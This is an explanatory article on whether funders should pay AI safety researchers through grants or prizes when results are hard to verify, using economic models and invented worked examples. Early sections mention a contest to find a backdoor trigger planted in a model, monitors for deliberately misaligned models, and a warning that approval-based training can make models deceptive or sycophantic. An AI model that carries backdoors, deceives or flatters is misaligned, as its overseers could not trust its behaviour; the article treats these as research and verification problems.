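# Prizes and subsidies for AI safety research when results are hard to verify

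## The funder's choice: pay for the work or pay for the result

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems trustworthy, as distinct from making them more powerful. A foundation or government that wants more of it can either give a team money at the start, whatever the research produces, or announce a reward and pay only when somebody produces the result. Economists have compared these arrangements since at least the 1980s, often with drugs, machines and aircraft in mind. Safety research adds a complication because the funder may be unable to tell whether the work succeeded, even once it is finished.

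### Three pieces of safety research

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which drew on comments from more than 100 participants at an April 2025 conference, divides AI safety research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it misbehaves.

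Some AI safety results are much easier for an outsider to check than others. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* describes one of the easier cases, a $50,000 contest run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The organisers planted a backdoor in a model, meaning a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and asked entrants to find the trigger. They already knew the answer, so they could recognise a correct entry at once. Mathematical proofs are also usually far easier to check than to find.

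A monitoring system is harder to judge. Suppose a team builds a supervisor from a weak model to flag malicious actions by a stronger model that the organisers have deliberately made misaligned. Judges can cap the supervisor's computing power and count the malicious actions it misses. But the count covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that the test model happens to show, and the funder probably cares most about models that nobody has built yet.

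A new training method for alignment, meaning one that gives a model the goals its developers intended, is the hardest of the three to judge. Judges can watch how the trained model behaves, but good behaviour under test is weak evidence that the method worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training a model on human approval can, if taken too far, make the model deceptive or sycophantic. A failed method could then look much like a successful one. Different evaluations of an AI system's values can also give very different answers depending on simple features of the experiment, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Delaney doubts that anyone can write detailed technical criteria for a solution to alignment, and suggests that a diverse panel of safety researchers judge any grand prize.

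For a funder, verification means deciding whether a claimed result is real. Engineers use the word more narrowly, to mean showing that a system meets its specification, and they use "validation" to mean checking that the specification was the right one. A funder has to worry about both, because a correct proof about the wrong property is no use to it.

### Why markets underfund the research

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI safety. A company that makes AI safer pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing. Companies and countries can also free-ride, which means waiting for others to do the work and then enjoying the result. If enough of them do, total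 spending falls short of what would be best for everyone together.

Safety tests are a good example. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a well-designed test of frontier AI systems becomes a public good once people use it as a common standard, because regulators, business customers and other researchers all rely on the scores but few of them helped pay for the test. The cost also recurs, since a test that distinguishes between today's systems may not distinguish between next year's.

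A company also has less reason to pay for research that would prevent a harm when it does not bear the damage. Many harms from AI fall on third parties who neither built nor bought the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the victims of AI-generated intimate imagery as an example. The incentive is weaker still when the harm is delayed or hard to trace to its source.

Companies still have commercial reasons to fund safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Accidents such as toxic output or bad advice cost those firms money, and both the firms and the provider can spend money to reduce these accidents. The firms generally spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the provider may spend too little because its fees recover only part of what its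 safety work is worth to others. Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

The case for outside money is strongest for those risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) contrasts them with hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Customers notice hallucinations, so a company that cured them would win business. Preventing a rare disaster does not reliably win business, and the basic research it needs has high upfront costs and produces findings that rivals can use. As evidence of neglect, the article cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. The survey measures opinion rather than the size of the shortfall, but it is consistent with the theory.

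Some safety research doesn't fit the definition of a public good well. A company can keep a finding to itself, which excludes others from using it. Blomquist and colleagues also note that some safety work advances AI capabilities, which gives companies a reason to fund it and governments a reason to restrict its spread. The public-good argument applies best to published research on rare and severe harms.

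Research of that kind lacks the usual commercial reward, so somebody has to pay for it directly. A patent pays an inventor through sales of the invention, but this fails for pure scientific knowledge because no private owner can collect its value, as *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) points out.

### Subsidies, prizes and what lies between

A subsidy is money that a funder pays towards the cost of research whatever the result, usually as a grant. A prize is a payment that a funder promises in advance and makes only if it judges that a result meets stated criteria. *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke and Chen, 2019) uses the common terms "push funding" for paying for inputs, through means such as grants and research tax credits, and "pull funding" for paying for results.

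Only an inducement prize is a prize in the strict sense above. The sponsor names a target in advance to get people to work on it. In everyday speech, "prize" also covers recognition prizes such as the Nobel Prize, which honour past achievements that no sponsor specifically requested. Retroactive funding is the broader practice of paying for completed work without having set criteria in advance.

The distinction between paying for work and paying for results can be unclear. Maurer and Scotchmer describe the silk industry of Lyon, where weavers who had improved a technique on their own initiative could petition a committee for a reward. The committee set the amount afterwards, partly by counting how many other weavers had adopted the improvement.

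An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if someone develops it. Delaney suggests one for devices that would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. Tying payment to purchases or sales rewards a product people use, whereas an ordinary prize might reward a prototype that nobody uses. But it can also leave a partly successful inventor with nothing. In 1992 sponsors offered $30 million for a super-efficient refrigerator, on condition that the winner sell 250,000 by 1997. Whirlpool won the contest but sold only 200,000, so it did not receive the money.

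A grant can also include milestone payments, which the funder releases only when the team meets agreed conditions. NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, which funded speculative ideas for space propulsion, used a looser version of this. It gave up to $75,000 to explore an idea and then, for some ideas, up to $500,000 to validate it.

Prizes also differ in how teams win them. Some go to the first team to reach a fixed goal. In 1996, the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million to the first private firm to carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Others go to whoever has done best by a date the sponsor sets, as in the air races of the 1920s and 1930s. Either kind may be winner-take-all, with one team receiving the whole prize even if others also succeed.

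A prize for reaching a fixed goal needs criteria exact enough for a stranger to apply, and the sponsor keeps its money if nobody reaches the goal. A deadline contest can use a vague description of what the sponsor wants. Maurer and Scotchmer show that this is useful when quality is easy to see but hard to prove in court, because the sponsor has committed to giving the money to someone and so gains nothing by pretending that the best entry is poor. But the sponsor must also pay when the best entry really is poor. A funder of alignment research, who cannot write exact criteria, might like the deadline contest because it doesn't need them, but dislike that without them it may have to pay for poor work.

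### What the funder cannot see

Hidden effort is work that the funder cannot observe and so cannot pay for directly. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. A funder can check that a team bought computers, but not easily how hard the team thought. Reimbursing the team's costs does not solve this. Maurer and Scotchmer remark that a researcher whose costs are reimbursed may go to the beach while claiming to attend conferences. Even an honest team may struggle to say how much of its staff time and overheads belongs to one project among several.

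Hidden ability is a team's private knowledge of its own chance of success, and it is one source of adverse selection. Grant applicants know things about their prospects that they cannot credibly convey, and weaker applicants have no reason to reveal them. A prize makes some use of this knowledge, because a team that expects to fail will stay away. But a strong team may receive far more than the minimum that would have made it do the work. This excess is called rent.

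When a funder verifies results, it may reject a real one or accept a failed or faked one. The true-positive rate is the chance that a real result passes, and the false-positive rate is the chance that a failed or faked one does. For the backdoor puzzle, the true-positive rate should be close to 1 and the false-positive rate close to 0. For an alignment method, nobody knows either rate with any confidence. Verification also costs money, and a stricter test that accepts fewer failed or faked results may reject more real ones.

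### A running example

To illustrate the comparison, this example uses invented figures, in thousands of dollars, and calculations that don't come from any published study. Suppose a team has a project that costs 100 and succeeds with probability 0.2. The first success is worth 1,000 to the funder, and a second success by another team would add nothing. The project produces 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 of value on average, which is more than its cost of 100, so it is worth doing.

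The funder can give a grant of 100 or offer a prize. To cover the team's cost on average, the prize must be at least the cost divided by the chance of success, 100 / 0.2 = 500. If verification is perfect and free, the grant and the prize compare as follows.

| | Grant of 100 | Prize of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Funder pays if the project succeeds | 100 | 500 |
| Funder pays if the project fails | 100 | 0 |
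| Funder's average payment | 100 | 100 |
| Funder's average gain, after payment | 100 | 100 |
| Team's gain if the project succeeds | 0 | 400 |
| Team's gain if the project fails | 0 | −100 |
| Team's average gain | 0 | 0 |

When only one attempt in five succeeds, a prize has to be five times the cost of an attempt because it must cover four failures along with each success. Maurer and Scotchmer make the same point about medicines. The drug industry's trade body estimated that fewer than one development effort in five yields a successful drug, so a scheme that rewards only successes must pay at least five times the average cost of an effort.

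The equal averages are an example of a general result. Rietzke and Chen show that a grant is equivalent to any prize with the same expected value when the funder knows everything the researcher knows and neither side minds risk. Even then, the two differ in who bears the risk. The funder loses 100 four times out of five under the grant, whereas under the prize the team bears that loss and must also have the 100 before it starts.

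The example relies on several simplifying assumptions. The team does the work whether or not anyone is watching, and both sides agree that the chance of success is 0.2. There is only one team, so no one duplicates its research. The funder recognises a success without error or expense. A payment next year is worth the same as a payment today, and the team has no other business that the money might affect, such as building its own AI systems. If any of these assumptions fails, a grant of 100 and a prize of 500 may no longer be equivalent, and either could be the better choice.

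### Kinds of evidence

Economic models can show exactly which assumption drives a result, and only they let a researcher vary one condition while holding all the others fixed. Their weakness is that the results depend on the modeller's assumptions. Rietzke and Chen, for example, assume that anyone can verify success at no cost, which is close to true of the backdoor puzzle but far from true of an alignment method. Maurer and Scotchmer conclude that no single mechanism is best and that comparisons make sense only within a particular kind of research.

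Experiments put people under different payment schemes, ideally at random, and compare what they produce. A well-run experiment can show that the scheme caused the difference. But most use short tasks and modest rewards, and a scheme that leads a volunteer to write a better program in ten days may have little effect on a research group deciding how to spend three years.

Historical data cover real money and long projects, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the prize or grant. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 inducement prizes. Sponsors had awarded 12 in full, after a median of three years, and one in part; two had ended with no award and three were still open. This is somewhat encouraging, but these are examples, chosen perhaps because they were memorable, and an award does not prove that the prize caused the work. In 1879 the Berlin Academy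 offered a prize for demonstrating that Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism were correct, and Heinrich Hertz did so long after the offer had expired.

The record of prizes and grants in AI safety is the most relevant evidence but also the most limited. It can show whether anyone entered a contest, what a programme cost and whether the judges found something to reward. It is harder to tell whether the winning work made AI safer, because anyone checking faces the same verification problem the judges did.

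## Models with one team and an easily checked result

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts, and later economists treat it as the classic starting point. In its model, as Maurer and Scotchmer describe it, every researcher has the same idea and only the funder is uninformed. *Prizes vs Patents*, an online summary of this literature, concludes from Wright's model that the best mechanism depends on what the funder knows. Later models make this more precise by assuming that the funder lacks particular pieces of information. The simplest have one team and a result that the funder can recognise for free, as the organisers of the backdoor puzzle could.

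### Ability, effort and investment

In the model of Rietzke and Chen, a project succeeds with probability θyρ(x). Investment, x, is spending that the funder can see and write into a contract, such as the purchase of computers. The team's effort, y, lies between 0 and 1, and the funder cannot see it. The team knows its own ability, θ, which economists call its type, but the funder knows only how ability varies across teams. The function ρ(x) lies between 0 and 1. It is zero when investment is zero, and rises more and more slowly as investment grows.

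Because the three terms multiply, a team needs both equipment and work to succeed. Better equipment also makes each hour of work more productive, which matters a great deal for grants.

A success is worth W to the funder and π to the team. The team's π might be profit from selling the result or the satisfaction of solving the problem, but it is too small for the team to start the project without help. The funder offers a contract with three terms: an investment the team must make, a grant g that it receives whether or not it succeeds, and a prize v that it receives only if it succeeds. A negative g is an entry fee. The prize cannot be negative, because a team that had to pay for succeeding could hide its success. Both sides are risk-neutral, so they care only about average gains and losses.

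If the funder knows θ and can see y, it can specify the work it wants, and grants are equivalent to prizes, as in the running example.

### Hidden effort favours a prize

Rietzke and Chen show that when the funder knows the team's ability but cannot see its effort, the best contract sets the prize equal to W, the full value of the result to the funder, and charges the team an entry fee. Because the team collects the whole benefit of success, it chooses the same effort the funder would have chosen. The fee returns the surplus to the funder.

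In the running example, this contract is a prize of 1,000 with an entry fee of 100. The team pays the fee plus 100 in its own costs and wins one time in five, so it breaks even on average. The prize equals the full value of a success to the funder, so the funder gains only the fee of 100, the same as its average gain before.

A plain grant does much worse here. Suppose the project's cost of 100 consists of 60 for visible equipment and 40 for hidden effort, and skipping the effort cuts the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.05 (these figures are also invented). A team that gains nothing from success will take a grant of 100, buy the equipment, skip the effort and keep the remaining 40. The funder has then paid 100 for an expected value of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.

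With a prize P, the effort adds 0.15 × P to the team's average winnings, so the team works if 0.15 × P is at least 40, which requires a prize of about 267. A prize of 500 is more than enough. A prize of 267 combined with a grant of 47 is also enough, and it costs the funder the same on average, 47 + 0.2 × 267, or about 100. The funder can therefore pay partly through a grant even when effort is hidden, as long as success is worth about 267 to the team from all sources together. A team that already valued success that highly, for its reputation or because it cared about the problem, would do the work on a grant alone.

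There is also a less obvious way for a grant to raise effort. In the main version of the model, the team's chosen effort is

y = (θρ(x)(v + π) / c)^β,

where c sets how costly effort is and β is the percentage by which effort rises when the reward for success rises by 1%. The grant g does not appear in this formula, since money that arrives regardless of the result gives no reason to work harder. But x does appear. A funder can make the grant conditional on more investment, and a team with better equipment then finds that an extra hour of work does more for its chances. When β is 1, doubling ρ(x) doubles the team's effort, and the chance of success rises fourfold because both terms have doubled.

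This indirect route fails if the team gets nothing from success (v and π are both zero), because the team then makes no effort however good its computers are. It also fails if equipment replaces effort instead of complementing it, because more investment would then lead the team to work less.

### Hidden ability favours a grant

The ranking reverses if the funder can see effort but not ability. Rietzke and Chen find that the funder then does best to offer every type of team a pure grant. A strong team is more likely to win a prize than a weak one, so a prize just large enough to attract the weak team gives the strong team more than it needs to take part. A grant avoids overpaying the strong team because it is worth the same to both.

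Suppose that half the teams in the running example succeed with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.4. Each attempt still costs 100. A prize of 500 pays the weaker teams an average of 100 and the stronger ones 200, so the funder pays an average of 150 per team. A grant costs 100 per team and buys the same research. The funder could cut the prize to 250, which would just cover the stronger teams' costs, but the weaker teams would then stay out and the funder would lose their worthwhile projects. The funder's gain, averaged over all the teams, is 150 with either prize and 200 with the grant.

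The best grant in this model does not cover the team's full costs. Stronger teams invest more and receive larger grants, but they must also pay more themselves. Otherwise a weak team could exaggerate its prospects to get a larger grant. A team that doubts it will collect π has little reason to invest its own money, so a co-payment helps distinguish strong teams from weak ones.

Rietzke and Chen cite some evidence for this from a US National Institutes of Health programme for small businesses, which did not require firms to share costs. About half of the firms with second-phase grants added their own money, and those firms were significantly more likely to bring an innovation to market. Screening would produce this pattern, although the extra money may itself have helped. Cost-sharing can also select for wealth. The US National Science Foundation no longer allows applicants to volunteer a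 contribution, after concerns that the practice favoured researchers with more capital over those with better projects.

So far the funder has known how ability is distributed across teams, though not how able any particular team is. In a new field it may not know the distribution either. Besanko, Tong and Wu (2017), in *Subsidizing Research Programs with "If" and "When" Uncertainty*, study a firm that doesn't know whether a breakthrough is possible, grows more pessimistic the longer it works without one, and eventually gives up. If the firm starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a breakthrough is possible, and that one would take ten years on average if so, then after ten years without success it puts the chance at about 27%. The funder knows neither how optimistic the firm is nor how optimistic such firms tend to be.

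A matching subsidy, which reimburses a fixed fraction of what the firm spends, works well in this setting. If a firm receives a tenth of the total benefit of a breakthrough and pays a tenth of the cost, it will continue for exactly as long as the total benefit justifies the total cost, whatever it believes about the odds. An unrestricted grant that runs until the breakthrough arrives makes a single firm give up sooner, partly because success would end the grant. If the research brings the team no benefit of its own, the matching rule would require the funder to reimburse all spending, and the team would have no reason to work or to stop.

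### When both are hidden

A funder usually can't observe a team's effort or its ability. Rietzke and Chen find that in this case the weakest teams may receive pure grants, while teams above some cutoff receive a prize that rises with their ability. The strongest teams also pay an entry fee, so their contract resembles the one for when only effort is hidden.

A funder can get a given level of effort from a team of known ability by investing more or by offering a larger prize. In the simplest version of the model, both leave the same rent to abler teams, but only investment also raises the chance of success directly. The funder should therefore pay for investment first, up to the efficient amount, and use a prize only if it still wants more effort. Investment may be enough for weak teams. The funder wants little effort from them, partly because any reward it offers them raises the rent it must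 leave to every stronger team. Hardly any teams are stronger than those at the top of the range, so rent is no longer a concern there, but the funder still needs to motivate effort.

Some teams receive pure grants if and only if, for the weakest type,

βθW < h(θ)π(1 + β).

The term h(θ) is the share of teams with ability above θ, divided by the density of teams at θ. It is large when many abler teams would collect rent. Pure grants therefore cover more types when the funder values the result less, the team has more reason of its own to succeed, effort responds less to money, or hidden ability is a more serious problem.

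In an example from Rietzke and Chen, ability is spread evenly between 2/3 and 1, and success is worth 4 to the funder and 1 to the team. The funder then uses pure grants only if β is below 1/7, which means that a 10% rise in the reward raises effort by less than about 1.4%. The weakest quarter of teams receive pure grants when β is 1/11, and the weakest 70% do when it is 1/35. If success were worth 100 times as much to the funder as to the team, β would have to be below about 0.005 for any team to receive a pure grant.

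Research on rare disasters looks much more like that last case, because nearly all the benefit goes to outsiders. With these numbers, a funder should offer every team some prize unless the team's effort hardly responds to money. A funder might reasonably assume this about committed safety researchers, but the assumption would be harder to defend for a contractor choosing among clients.

### Grants to teams that do no research

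A different model, in *How to Motivate Fundamental Innovation* (Bayar, Chemmanur and Liu, 2016), seems to contradict the finding that hidden ability favours grants. Many firms could attempt the same innovation at different costs, but too few try because each would capture only part of the innovation's value. When the funder can see each firm's costs, subsidies usually work better, but when it can't, prizes do.

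If the funder can see each team's costs, it can pay each team just enough to cover its shortfall, and pay nothing to teams that would have done the research anyway. A prize offers every team the same amount. Suppose two teams each have a 0.2 chance of success, but one attempt costs 50 and the other 100. Tailored grants cost an average of 75 per team. The more expensive team needs a prize of 500 to break even, and offering that prize to both teams has an expected cost of 100 per team.

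However, Bayar and colleagues allow for skimming, in which employees divert part of a subsidy to private use. Subsidies are still the better choice unless skimming is heavy. The break-even point depends on how much of the innovation's value the firms capture and on the cost of raising public money. Estimates for the United States put that cost at about 30 cents of economic damage per dollar of tax. At that rate, their formula gives a break-even skimming rate of about 38% if the firms capture 30% of the value, and about 19% if they capture none.

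If raising money did no economic harm, a prize would produce the ideal amount of research in this model, because rent would only transfer money to the team. A charity doesn't levy taxes, but it should still care about rent, since money it overpays to one team can't support another.

When the funder can't observe firms' costs, it has to offer every firm the same subsidy, because each firm would otherwise claim to be the type that receives the most. Firms that don't intend to do the research also apply, keep some of the money, and return the rest. A prize goes only to firms that took part in a successful attempt, so the funder wastes no money on firms that don't do the research.

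Bayar and colleagues disagree with Rietzke and Chen because of two assumptions. In Rietzke and Chen's model, every type of team is worth funding, and the danger is that the funder overpays the strong ones. They also make the grant conditional on an investment that the funder can see. Bayar and colleagues include firms that should not attempt the research, and assume that the funder cannot make a subsidy conditional on research spending. In their formulas, the whole advantage of prizes under hidden costs comes from money that employees skim or that idle firms do not return. Without those losses, subsidies and prizes lead the same number of firms to do the research.

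The running example can reproduce both results. The first column below uses the earlier mixture of weaker and stronger teams. In the second, half the applicants succeed with probability 0.2 and the other half cannot succeed, but the funder can't tell them apart and all of them accept grants.

| | Half succeed with probability 0.2, half with 0.4 | Half succeed with probability 0.2, half never |
|---|---|---|
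| Average value produced per capable team | 300 | 200 |
| Cost of grants per capable team | 100 | 200 |
| Average cost of a 500 prize per capable team | 150 | 100 |
| Funder's average gain with grants | 200 | 0 |
| Funder's average gain with the prize | 150 | 100 |

Real applicant pools probably contain all three kinds of team. If the capable teams divide equally between probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the prize costs 150 per capable team. Grants cost less than that if under a third of them go to hopeless teams, the same at exactly a third, and more above it.

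A funder that can recognise hopeless proposals should lean towards grants, and one that doesn't know who might solve the problem should lean towards a prize. Bayar and colleagues point out that NASA set up its Centennial Challenges, a series of prizes for space technology, partly to reach inventors it did not already know. A co-payment can also discourage hopeless applicants, but only if the funder can check the spending. If a team must contribute 10 towards a project costing 100, a hopeless team loses 10 if it carries out the project, but keeps the funder's 90 if it can get away with only pretending to.

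### The threat of no further grants

The models above treat the contract as a single transaction, but researchers often depend on a series of grants. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that this can solve the problem of hidden effort without any prize, because a researcher who takes the money and does nothing will get no more grants.

In their model, a researcher has λ ideas a year, each costing c to carry out, and receives a grant G for each one. With an interest rate of r, the future grants are worth (λ/r)(G − c) to the researcher after costs. Doing nothing on the current project saves c. The researcher therefore does the work if c is no more than (λ/r)(G − c), so the grant must be at least c(1 + r/λ).

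If the cost is 100 and the interest rate is 5%, a researcher with one idea a year needs a grant of at least 105 to stay honest. One with an idea every four years needs 120, and one with a good idea every twenty years needs 200. The funder doesn't have to know how often each researcher has ideas. If it offers 120, researchers who have ideas less often than every four years gain more from cheating once than from staying honest, and they drop out after they are caught. The amount above cost is rent that the funder pays to keep researchers honest, and it is small for productive researchers.

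The argument is weaker when honest work often fails. Maurer and Scotchmer acknowledge that the funder would then have to use a researcher's history of successes. The running example suggests that this history would take a long time to become informative. A team that works has a 0.2 chance of success on each project, and a team that skips the effort has a 0.05 chance. A funder that dropped every team with no successes after five projects would lose 33% of the working teams and keep 23% of the idle ones. After ten projects, 11% of the working teams would still have no successes.

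The threat also has no effect on a team that plans to disband after the current project or can easily find another funder who doesn't know its record.

### Rewarding an innovator with the next contract

Some research needs further work before anybody benefits. A prototype monitoring system, for example, might need a team to install and maintain it. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) examines whether the funder should reward the inventor with cash or with the contract for this later work.

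Che and colleagues confirm the usual advice that a funder should pay the inventor cash and then give the contract to whichever firm can do the later work most cheaply, provided the funder can see each firm's costs. If those costs are private, whichever firm gets the contract will earn some rent from it. The funder can use that rent as a reward by favouring the inventor in the competition for the contract when the innovation is valuable, and disadvantaging the inventor when it is poor.

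If the inventor's cost is only slightly above a rival's, a funder that still awards the inventor the contract loses only that difference, while the inventor gains the profit on the whole contract. The prospect of that profit encourages research effort. Che and colleagues conclude that the funder should rely mainly on the contract and add a cash prize only when the innovation is valuable enough. Chile and South Korea use a similar approach, giving firms that submit innovative proposals extra points when they bid for the resulting contract.

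This advice depends on firms not paying for the right to compete. If the funder could charge them an upfront fee equal to the rent they expected, a cash prize would again be better. The advice also doesn't apply when there is no later contract to award, as may be the case for a mathematical proof or a basic finding about how models learn.

### Risk aversion

A team that dislikes risk will not spend 100 for a one-in-five chance of winning 500. It needs a larger prize, and how much larger depends on how much it can afford to lose. The running example shows this if we assume that the team has logarithmic utility, which means that halving its savings hurts it as much as doubling them would help.

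| Team's savings before the project | Smallest prize it will accept | Funder's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3,100 | 620 |
| 500 | 821 | 164 |
| 2,000 | 555 | 111 |
| Any amount, if risk-neutral | 500 | 100 |

A grant of 100 would be enough in every row. For the poorest team, the necessary prize is more than three times the value of the result, so no sensible funder would offer it. For the richest, risk adds only 11 to the average payment, which might be worth paying to solve a problem of hidden effort. A foundation with many projects can absorb a failure more easily than a small team can, which is a reason for the foundation to carry the risk.

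Risk aversion therefore does most to weaken the case for the contract that handles hidden effort best. Under that contract, with an entry fee of 100 and a prize of 1,000, a team that fails loses 200. Under a grant of 47 and a prize of 267, it loses 53 and still has a reason to work.

Risk aversion also makes the evidence for these models harder to interpret. Rietzke and Chen cite Girth and Lopez's count of US government contracts between 2000 and 2014. About 95% of housekeeping contracts and 98% of construction contracts had a fixed price, which the contractor earns by delivering, much like a prize. Only 57% of space research contracts had a fixed price, and almost 28% reimbursed the contractor's costs. This pattern fits the idea that grants suit complex work, where contractors know much more than the government. But complex work is also riskier, and Rietzke and Chen admit that the pattern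 could come from contractors refusing to carry the risk.

### What the models take for granted

Most of these models share the running example's simplifying assumptions, such as prompt payment and no wasteful duplication between teams. They also assume that the funder keeps its promises and that a team can find the cash to start. Rietzke and Chen let the funder write a different contract for each level of ability, whereas a grant programme usually publishes one set of terms.

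Of these models' assumptions, the one that results are easily checked favours prizes most. Rietzke and Chen assume that a team can hide a success but cannot fake one. Che and colleagues consider measurable qualities, such as the speed of a medical test or the fuel efficiency of a vehicle, although they also analyse innovations whose value a contract cannot specify. If a hopeless team in the running example could fake a success at no cost and get it past the judges one time in five, a prize of 500 would be worth 100 to it on average. It would therefore enter, and the prize would cost 200 per capable team, the same as the grants.

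## Models with several teams that may all succeed

A funder picks the teams that receive a grant, but anyone who thinks they can win a prize can try for it, so several teams may work on the same problem and more than one may solve it. Each extra attempt raises the chance that somebody succeeds but costs money, and at some point another attempt isn't worth its cost.

### How many teams a prize attracts

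Suppose that n teams each make one attempt, and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. At least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the contest is winner-take-all and the funder breaks ties at random, every team has the same chance of ending up with the prize. From a prize of V, each team can therefore expect

V[1 − (1 − p)^n] / n.

The funder benefits from the nth team only if that team succeeds and all the others fail. If each team succeeds independently with probability p, the nth team therefore adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) times the value of a first success.

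In the running example, an attempt costs 100 and succeeds with probability 0.2, and a first success is worth 1,000. The formulas then give these figures.

| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Value added by the last team | Total value minus all teams' costs | Smallest prize that attracts this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 200 | 100 | 500 |
| 2 | 36% | 160 | 160 | 556 |
| 3 | 49% | 128 | 188 | 615 |
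| 4 | 59% | 102 | 190 | 678 |
| 5 | 67% | 82 | 172 | 744 |
| 8 | 83% | 42 | 32 | 961 |

Four teams are worth funding, because the fourth adds slightly more than its cost of 100 and the fifth adds less. But a prize of 1,000 attracts eight teams, because each can then expect to win about 104, and that would fall below 100 only if a ninth joined. The last four teams together cost 400 and add about 242 of value.

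With one team, a prize equal to the full value of the result gave exactly the right incentive. With several teams, the same prize attracts too many entrants, because part of what a new entrant expects to win would otherwise have gone to another team that also succeeded. The entrant counts that part as income, but the funder gets nothing extra for it.

A smaller prize solves the problem, because any prize between about 678 and 744 attracts exactly four teams. At 678, the funder pays an average of 0.59 × 678, or about 400, which is what four grants would cost. This makes the prize and the grants equivalent, as they were with one team.

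However, the funder has to know the costs and the odds to find this range. If an attempt really cost 80, a prize of 678 would attract six teams when only five were worth having. The calculation also assumes that each team knows how many others have entered. If a large pool of teams decided independently, a prize of 678 would attract an average of about 3.2 teams, but sometimes none and sometimes seven. The average gain would fall from 190 to about 153. A funder that gives grants instead chooses the number of teams directly.

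### When one team's success depends on another's

Teams often rely on the same idea, and if the idea is wrong, they all fail. Suppose the idea has a 0.5 chance of working, and each team succeeds with probability 0.4 if it does. Each team's overall chance of success is still 0.2, but the second team adds only 120 and the third only 72. Two teams are therefore worth funding instead of four, but a prize of 1,000 would attract four.

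A prize has an advantage here if the teams understand the problem better than the funder does. A funder that wrongly believed the teams were independent might give four grants, for an average gain of 35. If it offered a prize of 678 instead, only two teams would enter, since a third could expect to win only about 89. The funder's average gain would be about 103.

A second success can also be valuable because it replicates the first. If the teams are independent and a second success is worth 500, the sixth team adds about 107 and the seventh about 92, so six are worth funding at 100 each. But a race that stops at the first success won't deliver the replication, because the losing teams have no reason to finish. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) points out that sharing the prize has an obvious benefit when the funder wants several teams to succeed. It may be cheaper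 to wait for the first success before funding a replication. If the teams share an idea, the first success proves that the idea works and raises the next team's chance from 0.2 to 0.4. A grant of 100 for a replication would then buy 0.4 × 500 = 200 of expected value.

Teams can also avoid failing together by trying different ideas. If each team has its own idea, with the same odds as before, and the ideas are unrelated, the example returns to the independent case. It is then worth funding four teams again, and the best possible gain rises from 120 to 190.

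A winner-take-all prize encourages teams to try different ideas only up to a point. Suppose one team has chosen an idea, and a second team can either copy it or try a different one that succeeds with probability b. Copying gives the second team an expected 0.16V. Trying the different idea gives it 0.9bV, because it wins whenever it alone succeeds and half the time when both teams succeed. The second team therefore tries the different idea only if b is above about 0.178, but the funder would want it to do so whenever b is above 0.15. If b is between those figures, both teams pursue the more promising idea.

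### Restricting entry

In many economic models of contests, it is best to have only two competitors. *Contest Design and Optimal Endogenous Entry* (Fu and Lu, 2006) gives an unusually simple argument for this. In its model, each team pays a fixed cost to enter and then decides how hard to work. A team's chance of winning rises with its own work and falls with everyone else's. The funder has a fixed budget and wants as much total work as possible. It can put all the money into the prize, use some of it to subsidise entry, or charge an entry fee and add the proceeds to the prize.

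The best design leaves the teams with no rent, so the funder's money covers only their work and their entry costs. Total work therefore equals the budget minus the teams' combined entry costs, and each additional team reduces it. But a lone team would win without doing any work, so the best number of teams is two.

The funder charges each team a fee if entry is cheap and pays each a subsidy if it is expensive. As an invented example, suppose the budget is 400 and each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total work. If entry costs 50, the formulas give a fee of 100 per team and a prize of 600, and each team does 150 worth of work. If entry costs 150, they give a subsidy of 100 per team and a prize of 200, and each team does 50 worth of work.

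Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, also recommend two competitors for a large class of contests. Which two enter then matters a great deal, and they show that the usual auction formats generally fail to select the best-qualified teams. They propose a different format in which, as Fu and Lu describe it, every team pays its bid and only the two highest bidders may compete.

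*Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) studies a buyer who can't prove the quality of an innovation in court and can't charge entry fees. In a large class of contests, the buyer does best to invite two suppliers and let each name its own prize after doing the research, so that a supplier with a better innovation can ask for more. If one supplier is more efficient than the other, the buyer should handicap it, presumably because a strong favourite could otherwise win without much effort.

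Four teams are best in the running example because each one brings a separate chance of success. In Fu and Lu's model, one team's work is a perfect substitute for another's, so a third team adds only another entry cost. Letina and Schmutzler, in *Inducing Variety*, find that a buyer may want many suppliers when nobody knows which approach is best, because each one gives the buyer another result to choose from. A funder of alignment research probably wants more than two teams, though two might be enough for a well-understood engineering task.

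Restricting entry also defeats one of the main purposes of a prize, which is to reach inventors the funder doesn't already know. A funder that already knows which two teams are best could give them grants instead.

### Splitting the budget between a prize and subsidies

A funder can combine a prize with subsidies. Fu, Lu and Lu (2012), in *Incentivizing R&D*, analyse a sponsor that wants to improve the winning product and divides its budget between a prize and subsidies that make the competing firms more efficient. They find that the two are complements, and that the sponsor should spend more on subsidies and offer a smaller prize when the innovation is harder to achieve.

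In *Subsidy and Taxation in All-Pay Auctions under Incomplete Information* (Sela and Minchuk, 2021), subsidies lower the cost of each additional unit of work, whereas the entry subsidies above are the same however little work a team does.

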